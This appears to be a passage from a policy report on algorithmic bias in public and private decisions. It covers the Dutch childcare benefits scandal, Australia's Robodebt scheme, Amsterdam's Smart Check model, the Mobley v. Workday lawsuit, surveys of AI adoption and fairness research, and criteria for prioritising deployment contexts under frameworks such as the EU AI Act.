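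Studies of mortgage lending have produced more mixed results. Robert Bartlett and colleagues, in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2022, compared interest rates on loans for which government-backed bodies had taken on the default risk, so lenders had little reason to charge riskier borrowers more. Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher rates than comparable borrowers. Online lenders had a smaller gap than other lenders on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, but about the same gap on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Borrowers choose their lenders, so even the smaller gap may partly reflect who applies online. Lenders can also use software to set different prices for people who are less likely to shop around, and this could be just as profitable without a loan officer.

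## Inquiries and court cases

Inquiries and lawsuits can show what happened to people after a system flagged them, because investigators can obtain internal documents and question the officials who wrote them. Records of scores and outcomes rarely show this. Inquiries and lawsuits provide good evidence of how a system did harm, how long the harm lasted and what kept people from getting it put right, but almost none of how often such harm occurs, because systems that work well don't prompt them.

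### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. It pays in advance and checks the claims later, so parents who received too much have to repay the excess. From 2011 the benefits office, part of the tax authority, increasingly focused on fighting fraud. It went further after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash.

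The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded thousands of euros back from them, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The AI Incident Database includes a press account of one of them, Chermaine Leysner. In 2012, when she was a student with three small children, the authority demanded that she repay more than €100,000 in benefits going back to 2008. She was born in the Netherlands and has Surinamese roots, and it is still unclear why the authority picked her. The risk model at the centre of the scandal can't have been the reason, because the authority only started using it in April 2013.

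### How the risk model chose claims

After Amnesty International criticized the model in a report, the junior finance minister described it to parliament in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Each month, before payments went out, the model gave every new or changed claim a score between 0 and 1 for the risk that it contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims by hand as they had time for.

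The office had trained the model on claims that staff had already found correct or incorrect. The model gave weight to features more common among the incorrect claims, such as a long distance between home and nursery, existing benefit debts or a small contribution by the parents. Poorer parents receive larger subsidies and so contribute less, which made a small contribution a sign of low income.

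Another indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff included it because of the Bulgarian fraud and because, in their experience, foreign applicants made more mistakes. Journalists often report that the model also penalised Dutch people with a second nationality, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists second nationality among the model's indicators. The minister denied this, saying that someone with Dutch and Moroccan nationality got exactly the same score as someone who was only Dutch.

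The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded in *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020, that the tax administration's benefits office had broken the law in three ways: it had kept records of Dutch parents' second nationalities, used nationality in its risk model, and used nationality when searching for organised fraud. The regulator judged the last two discriminatory because the unequal treatment was out of proportion to its aim. Government auditors also found that staff had looked up second nationalities during fraud investigations. Some of the discrimination therefore came from officials' own searches and would have occurred without any model.

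Among the 1,000 childcare claims that the model scored highest, the over-represented groups included single parents, people without Dutch nationality, city dwellers and families with incomes below €20,000. The minister said this was partly because low-income families receive the largest benefits, but conceded that she couldn't rule out bias.

The office later retrained the model on the claims it had selected, the same arrangement that went wrong in the mathematical model of police patrols. It also added some randomly chosen claims, which should have limited the problem. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the nationality indicator lost influence over the years as the model received more examples of correct claims from foreign applicants, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. This suggests that retraining can weaken a bias as well as strengthen it. But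 the quality of the examples depended on the accuracy of the office's checks. If the office lost a parent's documents and recorded the claim as incorrect, the model could have learned from that mistake.

### From a selected claim to a debt

The staff who checked a claim knew neither its score nor why the model had selected it. They couldn't defer to the score the way volunteers in experiments defer to an AI's advice, but they also couldn't tell whether the reason for the check was sensible.

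Selection alone led the office to hold back the first payment on a new claim, sometimes for months, or the increase on an existing one. If staff thought something was wrong, they asked the parent for documents. The minister admitted that the office wrongly cut the benefit when parents didn't send these or when it failed to record them properly.

The strict reading of the law turned small mistakes into large debts. If a parent received €10,000 in a year and could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share, the office could demand the whole €10,000 back. When it decided a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it also refused the usual instalment plan, so a family on a low income could spend years in debt.

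The tax authority had a separate blacklist of possible fraudsters, which included unsubstantiated tips. Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports that 270,000 people were on it. Being on the list raised a parent's score in the childcare system, according to the press account in the AI Incident Database, and people had no way to find out why they were listed. An unsubstantiated tip recorded in one part of the authority could therefore lead another part to suspect a parent.

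It is hard to say how much of the damage the model caused. Parents can claim compensation for benefit years going back to 2005, eight years before the model existed, and many were harmed when investigators treated every customer of a suspect childminding agency as a fraudster. If the office had chosen claims to check at random, the strict rules would still have ruined some of the parents it checked, though fewer of them would have been poor, single or foreign. The model's main effect was probably to concentrate a harsh policy on the people least able to withstand it.

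### Why appeals failed and what redress costs

Parents could appeal, but the courts applied the same strict reading of the law. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the repayment of entire benefits until October 2019. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) quotes Aleid Wolfsen, the head of the data protection authority, who called its rulings "of an unprecedented seriousness". A right of appeal is often suggested as a remedy for bias in an office that people can't avoid. It helped parents little here because the judges agreed with the rule that was harming them.

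Other checks were slow or relied on wrong information. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the office for disproportionate harshness. That July, the tax authority told the privacy regulator that it held no data on Dutch parents' second nationalities and didn't use nationality to choose whom to check. The office's director corrected the statement in April 2019. The office's staff had evaluated the model's technical performance and the money it brought in, but did not properly examine who received high scores until late 2019. They completed the legally required privacy assessment in March 2021, eight months after shutting the model down for good.

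A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that government, parliament and the courts had all failed the families, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged. It must also pay for larger losses, cancelled debts and the staff who assess claims, and official estimates of the total cost have run to several billion euros. The regulator's fines were far smaller, at €2.75 million over the childcare benefit and €3.7 million over the blacklist.

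### Robodebt

Australia had a similar scandal without any machine learning, which helps separate the effect of AI from that of automation and policy. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the Robodebt scheme to look for people who had earned more than they reported while receiving welfare. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year. The software divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

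Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, and that the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. She earned nothing while on benefits, so she owes nothing. But the software would average her income over the year to A$500 a fortnight, reduce each of her 13 payments by A$200, and calculate a debt of A$2,600.

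The government then expected her to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from several years earlier. Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that heard first appeals ruled that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings in the individual cases, did not appeal to the level where decisions are published, and kept using averaging on everyone else.

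In 2021 a federal judge said the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government refunded what it had collected and paid A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Robodebt harmed people on this scale without a biased dataset or an opaque model. Anyone who understood the calculation could see what was wrong with it. The formula assumed steady earnings, so it was most often wrong about people with irregular work. In both scandals, people on low incomes could not avoid the institution and bore the burden of proof, and officials kept collecting debts after they had reason to doubt them. Replacing the Dutch model with a simple, transparent rule would have removed none of these problems. Automation did matter in Australia, because staff could never have raised so many debts if they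 had had to investigate each case individually.

Machine learning affected who came under suspicion. The Dutch office had no written rule that single parents on low incomes should come first, so nobody could challenge one. The pattern became visible only after officials looked at who had the highest scores.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

The scandal did not end the use of such software in the Netherlands. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports the data protection authority's view that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms. Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, a model it developed from 2021 to decide which welfare applications deserved further investigation.

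MIT Technology Review (2025) investigated the project with the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, using versions of the model and test results that the city disclosed on request. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant. When early tests showed bias, the developers changed the weights of different cases in its training data. The City of Amsterdam then stated in the public register of algorithms that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, and that it was better than staff at spotting applications worth investigating. Comparing the model with the people it would replace was the right test, but most institutions in this field have never run it.

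Some biases, including one against women, remained when the city piloted the model on real applications, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the project. The model was also ineffective, and the city abandoned it.

A model can pass its tests and fail in a pilot because new applicants differ from those in the old records. The old records also contain outcomes only for people whom staff had chosen to investigate. To learn how often the model wrongly flags men and women, a city also has to investigate applications that the model did not flag, and it needs many cases. If the pilot included 50 honest women and 50 honest men, and the model wrongly flagged 20 of the women and 14 of the men, the rates would be 40% and 28%. The difference would give a $z$ of only about 1.27, so it could easily be due to chance. A larger pilot would show whether the gap is real, but it would also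 mean investigating more people who had done nothing wrong.

One could read the outcome as a success, because the city checked its model before relying on it and stopped when the results were bad. The outcome also suggests that good intentions, a small set of inputs and repeated bias tests don't guarantee a fair model. The council that represents the city's welfare recipients had objected that the city should not be treating applicants as suspects in the first place, a concern that no change to the training data could have resolved.

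### Mobley v. Workday

The benefits cases each involve one office, while Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday concerns who is responsible when a vendor's software screens applicants for many employers. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against him or anyone else. Judge Rita Lin has so far ruled only on which claims can proceed.

American job discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was neither. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because such agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the job advertisements himself. But the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agent. Lin reasoned that if employers had delegated to Workday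 the task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others, Workday was their agent and could itself be liable.

Lin tested the argument with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, which means nobody would be liable for it if the vendor could not be.

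Lin explained that a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent under this theory, even if an employer used the spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, because the product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of the company whose email program delivers the rejection. Whether a company is an agent depends on the function the employer has delegated, not on whether a person or a program carries it out. The EEOC's *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) had supported Mobley's position.

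Lin also accepted that Mobley's hundred-odd rejections made an unequal effect plausible. She compared them to a hundred qualified applicants with his characteristics all failing to get jobs at one employer. The rejections are enough to start a case but would be weak proof at trial. Unlike applications from a hundred different people, Mobley's all shared one résumé, and something in it unrelated to race, age or disability might explain the rejections, so proving an unequal effect would require data on other people.

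In May 2025 the federal district court for Northern California provisionally allowed the age claim against Workday to proceed as a collective action. People over forty could join if Workday's AI features had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday said the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* quotes Judge Lin's reply: "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

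The plaintiffs later added claims under California's job discrimination law, and on June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss them. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, summarises the order. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, and Lin found this enough to connect the claims to the state even for applicants who live elsewhere. Workday also argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Lin rejected this, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. If that ruling stands, applicants would not have to win a case against each employer before holding the vendor responsible.

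The same order allowed one plaintiff to argue that the tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. HR Dive reports that she has asthma and has survived cancer. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

Evidence of bias has been difficult to get. According to Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday could withhold its own bias-testing data as privileged because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results. The privilege may encourage companies to test honestly, but it also keeps what could be the most direct evidence of bias from the people who say bias harmed them. Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics only because the company volunteered its records.

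More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and to deny the plaintiffs' request for wider classes, which it said would "sweep in millions of applicants". According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of those who joined. It also argues that the data available to the plaintiffs' expert did not include applicants' ages and that the expert offered no opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin will hear both motions in March 2027.

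Workday also says that its role must be judged job by job, because each employer decides whom to reject. Auditors have good reasons to test positions separately too, but in court that approach could leave rejected applicants without a workable case. Few people can afford to sue over one job, and a single position may have too few applicants to prove discrimination. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that something common to Workday's tools affected them all.

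### The dispute over disparate impact

Mobley's case also depends on disparate impact, the US term for indirect discrimination, which is a contested part of American law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not require a high school diploma and test scores that excluded far more Black applicants than white ones and had no proven connection to the work. Congress wrote the principle into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday intended to discriminate, because knowing about an unequal effect is not the same as intending it. Mobley's federal claims could continue only under disparate impact.

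On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. Its supporters argue that employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will make the results equal by considering race, which is itself discrimination. New Haven, Connecticut, did this when it threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had broken the law. Supporters also think it unfair to hold an employer responsible for differences in schooling or experience that it did nothing to create.

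Defenders reply that a statistical gap alone doesn't make an employer liable. An employer that shows the practice is job-related and necessary loses only if it refused an equally good alternative with less unequal effects. They also point out that intent is hard to prove even when a person made the decision. A model has no intentions, and its developers may not know about its bias, so a law that prohibited only deliberate discrimination would not cover much of this bias.

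The objection to considering race is strongest when the only way to close a gap is to apply different standards to different groups. It is weaker when a better design would close the gap, as with the hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness. Disparate-impact liability gives companies a reason to look for such improvements before someone else does.

Federal agencies have acted on the order. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, a sharp change from its support for Mobley the year before. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, and in June 2026 it issued an opinion against the employment guidelines. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own lawsuits.

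Courts also disagree about how far the statutes go. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims over age. Lin disagrees, and in July 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately. If an appeals court sides with Workday, the federal age claim that 15,000 people have joined could fail regardless of what the software did.

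Some states have instead tightened their rules on AI in hiring. California's civil rights rules have expressly covered automated hiring tools since October 2025, and an Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026. An applicant's protection from a biased screening tool therefore depends increasingly on which state's law applies, even though the same vendor may serve employers across states.

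## Surveys of where AI is used and what fairness researchers study

Inquiries and lawsuits concern institutions that somebody had reason to investigate. Estimates of how many other institutions use AI come mainly from surveys and government registers. These sources usually record whether an institution has an AI tool, which is easier to establish than whether its decisions depend on it.

### Three figures about hiring

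Bommasani and colleagues write that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, citing *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 study by Fuller, Raman and colleagues. In early 2020, a survey firm questioned 2,275 senior leaders at companies with at least 50 employees, split about equally between the United States, Britain and Germany. Of these companies, 63% had a recruitment management system, the software that organises applications (75% in the United States). The 90% figure covers only companies with such a system, of which 94% used it to filter or rank applicants for middle-skilled jobs and 92% for high-skilled jobs. That is about 59% of all the companies surveyed. If American companies with a system used it this way as often as the others, the American figure would be about 70%.

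The question covered simple rules as well as machine learning. For example, 48% of employers filtered out applicants for middle-skilled jobs who had been out of work for more than six months, which software can do without AI. The survey still contains good evidence that employers depend on these systems. Of the employers with a system, 88% thought their process rejected qualified applicants for high-skilled jobs because the applicants didn't match the exact criteria, but they still used it.

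Bone and colleagues repeat the figure that 62% of UK companies use AI for hiring, which comes from The Global Recruiter's *AI used by 73 per cent of Recruiters*. Zinc, a company that sells background checks, surveyed 1,000 human resources and recruitment workers, and 62% of them said they relied on AI to screen candidates. This is a share of workers rather than companies, and several of them may work for the same company. It also covers only screening. According to Knowles (2025), in *AI reshapes UK recruitment, sparking concerns over empathy loss*, 73% used AI anywhere in hiring and 37% automated rejections entirely.

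The claim that over 60% of the Fortune 100 use one vendor's algorithms is the weakest of the three. It comes from UNLEASH's *Inside HireVue’s acquisition of Modern Hire* (2023), which is based on an interview with HireVue's chief executive in the week his company bought Modern Hire, a competitor. The two companies together "served" over 60% of the Fortune 100, which could include customers that used HireVue only to record video interviews. HireVue described Modern Hire alone as serving nearly half of the Fortune 100, so most of the large companies in the combined figure were already Modern Hire's customers. The figure is evidence that the market was becoming more concentrated, but not that sixty large employers screened people with the same algorithm.

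### Having a tool and depending on it

Newer surveys of hiring produce very different figures, partly because they ask different questions. In April 2024, one in four members of SHRM, the American human resources association, reported using AI to support any HR activity, according to Lewis Silkin's *Navigating the job market with AI tools*. Workplace Journal's *AI now plays decisive role in hiring process, study finds* (2026) reports that 73% of employers in a survey of 1,000 hiring managers used AI in hiring decisions. In the same survey, 65% of the managers said AI rejected applicants before anyone reviewed them. The 2024 figure for companies that reject applicants without human review was 21%. Some of that rise is probably real, but MyPerfectResume, the company behind the newer survey, sells help with writing résumés, and the managers it surveyed may not resemble employers in general.

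Much of the AI in recruitment isn't used to assess candidates. Nearly eight in ten Irish employers use AI in recruitment, most commonly to write and publish job advertisements, according to RTÉ's *Nearly 8 in 10 employers using AI in recruitment*. Of 500 recruiters surveyed by the job site CV-Library, 83% used AI to speed up hiring in some way, while 28% relied on it to manage a high volume of applications (The Independent's *Recruiters admit to using AI robots for job interviews* (2026)). The 28% figure is the better guide to how many recruiters have built AI into their decisions.

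Official surveys of AI use in finance depend just as much on which firms they include. The UK government found in early 2025 that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. In 2024, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate financial firms, had put adoption at around 75%, but they surveyed only 118 firms. Tech Monitor reported that 95% of the insurers surveyed used AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites both the 21% and 75% figures, and notes that across the economy larger firms adopt AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones.

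In the regulators' latest survey, published in October 2026, the overall adoption figure rose to 86% (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). Outside suppliers provided the AI for 53% of "high-materiality" systems, roughly those that matter most to the firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The 53% figure doesn't show how many suppliers there are, so it can't show how close the industry is to a monoculture.

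Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) is more useful for understanding decisions about borrowers, which neither survey figure isolates. It found that 54% of the financial firms surveyed worldwide were at least piloting AI to model credit risk, compared with 79% for automating internal processes. A pilot may not affect any real loan, so the share of lenders that depend on such models is probably lower.

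### What the American register shows

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their uses of AI. The latest lists 3,611 uses, more than double the previous year's 1,757, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69% because it counts more uses in the earlier year. A Brookings researcher told FedScoop that the growth probably reflected both new uses and better reporting, along with a huge increase in NASA's list. Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the listed uses (Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026)).

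Brookings sorted some agencies' uses by purpose:

- Welfare: 17 uses at the Social Security Administration support service delivery and benefits processing, about half of its list.
- Health: 166 uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs and 89 at the Department of Health and Human Services support medical and health services.
- Policing: 170 uses at the Justice Department and 86 at the Department of Homeland Security support law enforcement.

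These numbers count entries in a list and don't measure how many people each use affects. One model that helps decide pension or disability claims could matter to more people than a hundred tools for searching case files. The Dutch childcare model would have been one entry, and Robodebt might not have appeared in a register of AI because it used simple averaging.

The inventory includes an official test of how much a decision depends on AI. Agencies must mark a use as "high-impact" if its output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects, and 445 uses had this label in 2025. The previous year's rule was broader and covered systems that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of these cases, the agency's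 reason was that the system was not the principal basis for a decision.

The older rule was better suited to finding bias. In the résumé experiment and the hospital study, biased software affected decisions that people made, but an agency could truthfully say that neither system was the principal basis for a decision.

Even among the uses that agencies do label high-impact, the entries for more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about testing, monitoring, appeals or other safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether an agency skipped a test or ran it without reporting it.

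A federal list is also a poor guide to education and most policing, because state and local governments run American schools and most police forces. It leaves out most private hospitals, lenders and employers too.

### Where fairness research has gone

In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) give the broadest count of what researchers study. They searched computer science and law databases for work on algorithms that might discriminate, screened 6,027 results and kept 1,570 papers. The share of papers that focused on a particular domain rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023, when the most common domains were health, criminal justice, the courts and employment. Most papers still offered general methods or arguments.

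Lenders and Oloo did not count a paper as criminal justice research just because it proposed a new fairness method and tested it on COMPAS data. The paper had to go further, for instance by consulting people who work in the field or considering the relevant law. Only 12 papers in their collection dealt specifically with policing, and three with insurance. Eight focused on people with disabilities, although disability is one of the grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday.

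Fairness researchers seem to take up topics after scandals. Papers on criminal risk assessment increased after ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, and papers on employment increased after the news in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped its résumé screener. Following scandals is a reasonable way to find problems, but it directs research towards systems that a journalist or an insider has been able to examine.

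Most of the papers came from North America and Europe, and most of those that named a place were about the same regions. Lenders and Oloo use an example from education to show what this focus can miss. When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped A-level exams, an algorithm predicted students' grades instead. Upol Ehsan and colleagues studied its effects in Bangladesh, where schools also teach for these British exams. The algorithm used results from mock exams, which were not a normal part of schooling there, so students had to take hurriedly arranged tests. Bangladeshi schools were also less likely to have digital records of past results. Where these were missing, the algorithm substituted international averages, which were often lower than the schools' actual results. Checking the algorithm only on British schools would not have revealed either problem.

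Researchers concentrate on a few datasets even more than on a few topics. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, examined 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and found 226 datasets. Over 100 appeared in only one article. The most popular were Adult, used in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35.

Adult consists of answers to an American census survey from March 1994, and researchers typically use it to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. No employer or lender makes that decision, so a method that equalises the predictions between men and women may be useless to either. Many articles use German Credit to test for bias by sex, but its documentation shows that a borrower's sex can't be reliably recovered from the data. Fabris and colleagues question whether any of the three should serve as a general test of fairness, citing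 contrived tasks, coding mistakes, and noisy or old data.

Lenders and Oloo classified papers by title and abstract and would have missed much of what medical or actuarial journals publish. Their count stops in 2023, when they found just 13 papers on generative AI. Many of the audits of language models from 2025 and 2026, including those by Gao and colleagues and by Castleman and colleagues, are about hiring. Employment's share may have grown since 2023, but a few prominent papers aren't enough to confirm that without a new count.

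### What applicants and practitioners say

In CV-Library's research, 53% of job seekers believed that AI had rejected them without a person looking at their application, and 63% of candidates thought AI-led recruitment was less fair than human judgement (The Independent's *Four in five recruiters using AI to speed up hiring process* (2026)). Applicants can rarely check whether a person looked at their application. The view that AI-led recruitment is less fair is a general opinion, which someone could hold because they dislike talking to a machine, think the software is inaccurate or expect it to discriminate.

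In 2020, Fuller and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 people in three countries who were, or had recently been, out of work or working fewer hours than they could. When asked which of employers' criteria stopped them from finding work, 36% chose years of experience, the most common answer. 71% said it would help if job titles matched the tasks, and 64% said it would help if employers listed only essential skills. These complaints are about bad requirements, which software can enforce equally on every group.

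People who use the tools have doubts as well. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 51% of employers were confident that companies use AI fairly in layoffs, while 23% doubted it. In Zinc's survey, 71% of HR professionals thought automation made hiring less personal. AB magazine's *AI fears are growing* reports that 54% of board-level leaders worldwide have concerns about AI in recruitment.

Companies that sell recruitment services paid for several of these surveys and chose the questions. Zinc's cofounder, for example, used the company's survey results to argue that AI can make hiring "more human" if employers use it thoughtfully. The surveys also cover only work, so they can't show whether people would prioritize a fairer job search over a fairer benefits office.

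### Where use, research and concern differ

"Not covered" in the table means that these surveys of workers and employers did not ask about the domain.

| Domain | Evidence of use | Fairness research up to 2023 | Views of people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 73% of employers in a 2026 survey use AI in hiring decisions | Among the leading domains | 63% of candidates think AI-led recruitment less fair |
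| Credit and insurance | 54% of financial firms at least piloting credit risk models; 95% of UK insurers surveyed in 2024 using AI for something | Three papers specifically on insurance | Not covered |
| Health | 166 uses at Veterans Affairs | Among the leading domains | Not covered |
| Education | Most schools outside the federal inventory | A category of its own, but not a leading one | Not covered |
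| Welfare | 17 uses at Social Security | Counted within the public sector | Not covered |
| Policing | 170 law enforcement uses at the Justice Department | 12 papers | Not covered |

The gap between use and research is clearest in insurance and policing. Welfare is harder to judge because Lenders and Oloo did not count it separately, but it has produced two of the best-documented scandals and has few entries in the register. The other large gap is in the last column. Claimants, patients and people stopped by police might raise concerns that researchers overlook, as Amsterdam's welfare recipients did.

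The number of papers about a domain doesn't show how much harm AI does there. Insurers might use AI mostly to summarise documents, in which case three papers could be nearly enough. Health might deserve still more research even though it already has the most papers, since a mistake there can kill someone. A domain with many papers may still be poorly protected, particularly if many of them test methods on the same old dataset. Setting priorities requires judging what is at stake for people in each domain, which these counts don't measure.

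Registers of AI use are also least complete for the tools that are easiest to start using. The White House budget office (OMB), in its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), lets agencies combine their entries for off-the-shelf commercial AI because listing every use separately would not be feasible. The Justice Department withholds some of its uses, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. In an earlier review, GAO recommended that fifteen agencies correct or complete their inventories.

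Staff can also use a chatbot without their institution deciding to adopt one. In Zinc's survey, 59% of HR professionals said they used tools such as ChatGPT to draft interview questions and tasks for candidates. A caseworker could paste a claimant's letter into a chatbot and ask whether the story sounds credible. If enough caseworkers did this every day, the chatbot's biases could affect the office's decisions even though the office had never bought it, tested it or listed it in a register.

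## How to rank deployment contexts and social domains

A caseworker may paste a claimant's letter into the same chatbot that a newspaper uses to shorten its articles. If the model is biased, it may affect many more readers than claimants, but a claimant could lose their income. Deciding which use to examine first means comparing a few large harms with many small ones.

### Criteria that follow from the argument

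The argument for putting institutions first gives reasons to consider eight features of a deployment context. Three determine how much harm a bias does directly: how many people the system judges, how large the gap between groups is, and how badly a wrong decision hurts someone. Multiplying these makes sense because a system that treats groups equally does no harm through bias, however many people it judges. A scorecard that gave each of the three one to five points and added them up could rank a fair system above a biased one. A perfectly fair system that made life-and-death decisions about millions of people would get 11 points out of 15, while a biased system that scored three on each feature would get 9.

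Four more features affect how far the harm goes. The first is whether it can be reversed. An office can repay a refund it withheld, but it can't give back years spent in debt. The second is whether people can avoid the decision or appeal against it, which matters because the argument depends on people being unable to leave the institution easily. These two features overlap, because an appeal is often how people reverse an error, so an evaluator should take care not to count the same fact twice. The other two are the number of institutions that share the system and whether its results feed back into its data.

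The last feature is the size of the gap under the practice the software replaced. Suppose a fraud score wrongly flags 5 percentage points more of a minority group of 20,000 people than of everyone else, and that the gap was 7 points when caseworkers made the decisions. The software has spared 400 people, and withdrawing it would hurt them. But the remaining gap still means 1,000 people are wrongly flagged, so the office should stay high on the list. The earlier gap mostly helps to choose the remedy, which here is to repair the software and keep it.

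For the best-documented systems, the evidence covers only some of these features:

| System | Gap between groups | Avoiding or appealing | Institutions sharing it | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare model | Some groups over-represented among high scores, size of bias unknown | One office, and courts upheld its harsh rule until 2019 | One | Office retrained the model on claims it had selected |
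| US tax credit audits, 2014 | 3.00% audit rate for Black claimants, 1.04% for others | One agency, which usually withholds the refund | One | Unknown |
| Hospital software | At the same high score, 4.8 chronic conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for White | Doctors could overrule it but did little to offset the bias | Many health systems | Unknown |
| Pymetrics | Adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 of 772 positions | Other employers, some with the same vendor | 156 | Unknown |

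The studies and inquiries behind these entries did not measure the gap under the earlier practice, which makes it the hardest criterion to apply.

All eight features belong to deployment contexts, so a ranking of social domains has to be built from the contexts in each domain. The result depends on how those contexts are combined. If education contained one disastrous exam-grading system and thousands of harmless tutoring tools, it would rank high by its worst context and perhaps low by its average. An inspector choosing what to visit needs the ranking of contexts, while a domain ranking is more useful to a funder or government deciding where to look for unexamined contexts.

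### The European Union's high-risk list

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices and imposes extra duties, such as human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. The Act's *Annex III* lists eight high-risk areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. It names particular uses within each area. Those under employment include placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications, and deciding on promotion or dismissal. Those under essential services include deciding who gets public benefits, scoring creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and sorting emergency calls.

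These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them. They will now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendment also makes it easier to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, as described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. That could help auditors, who often don't know which group a person belongs to.

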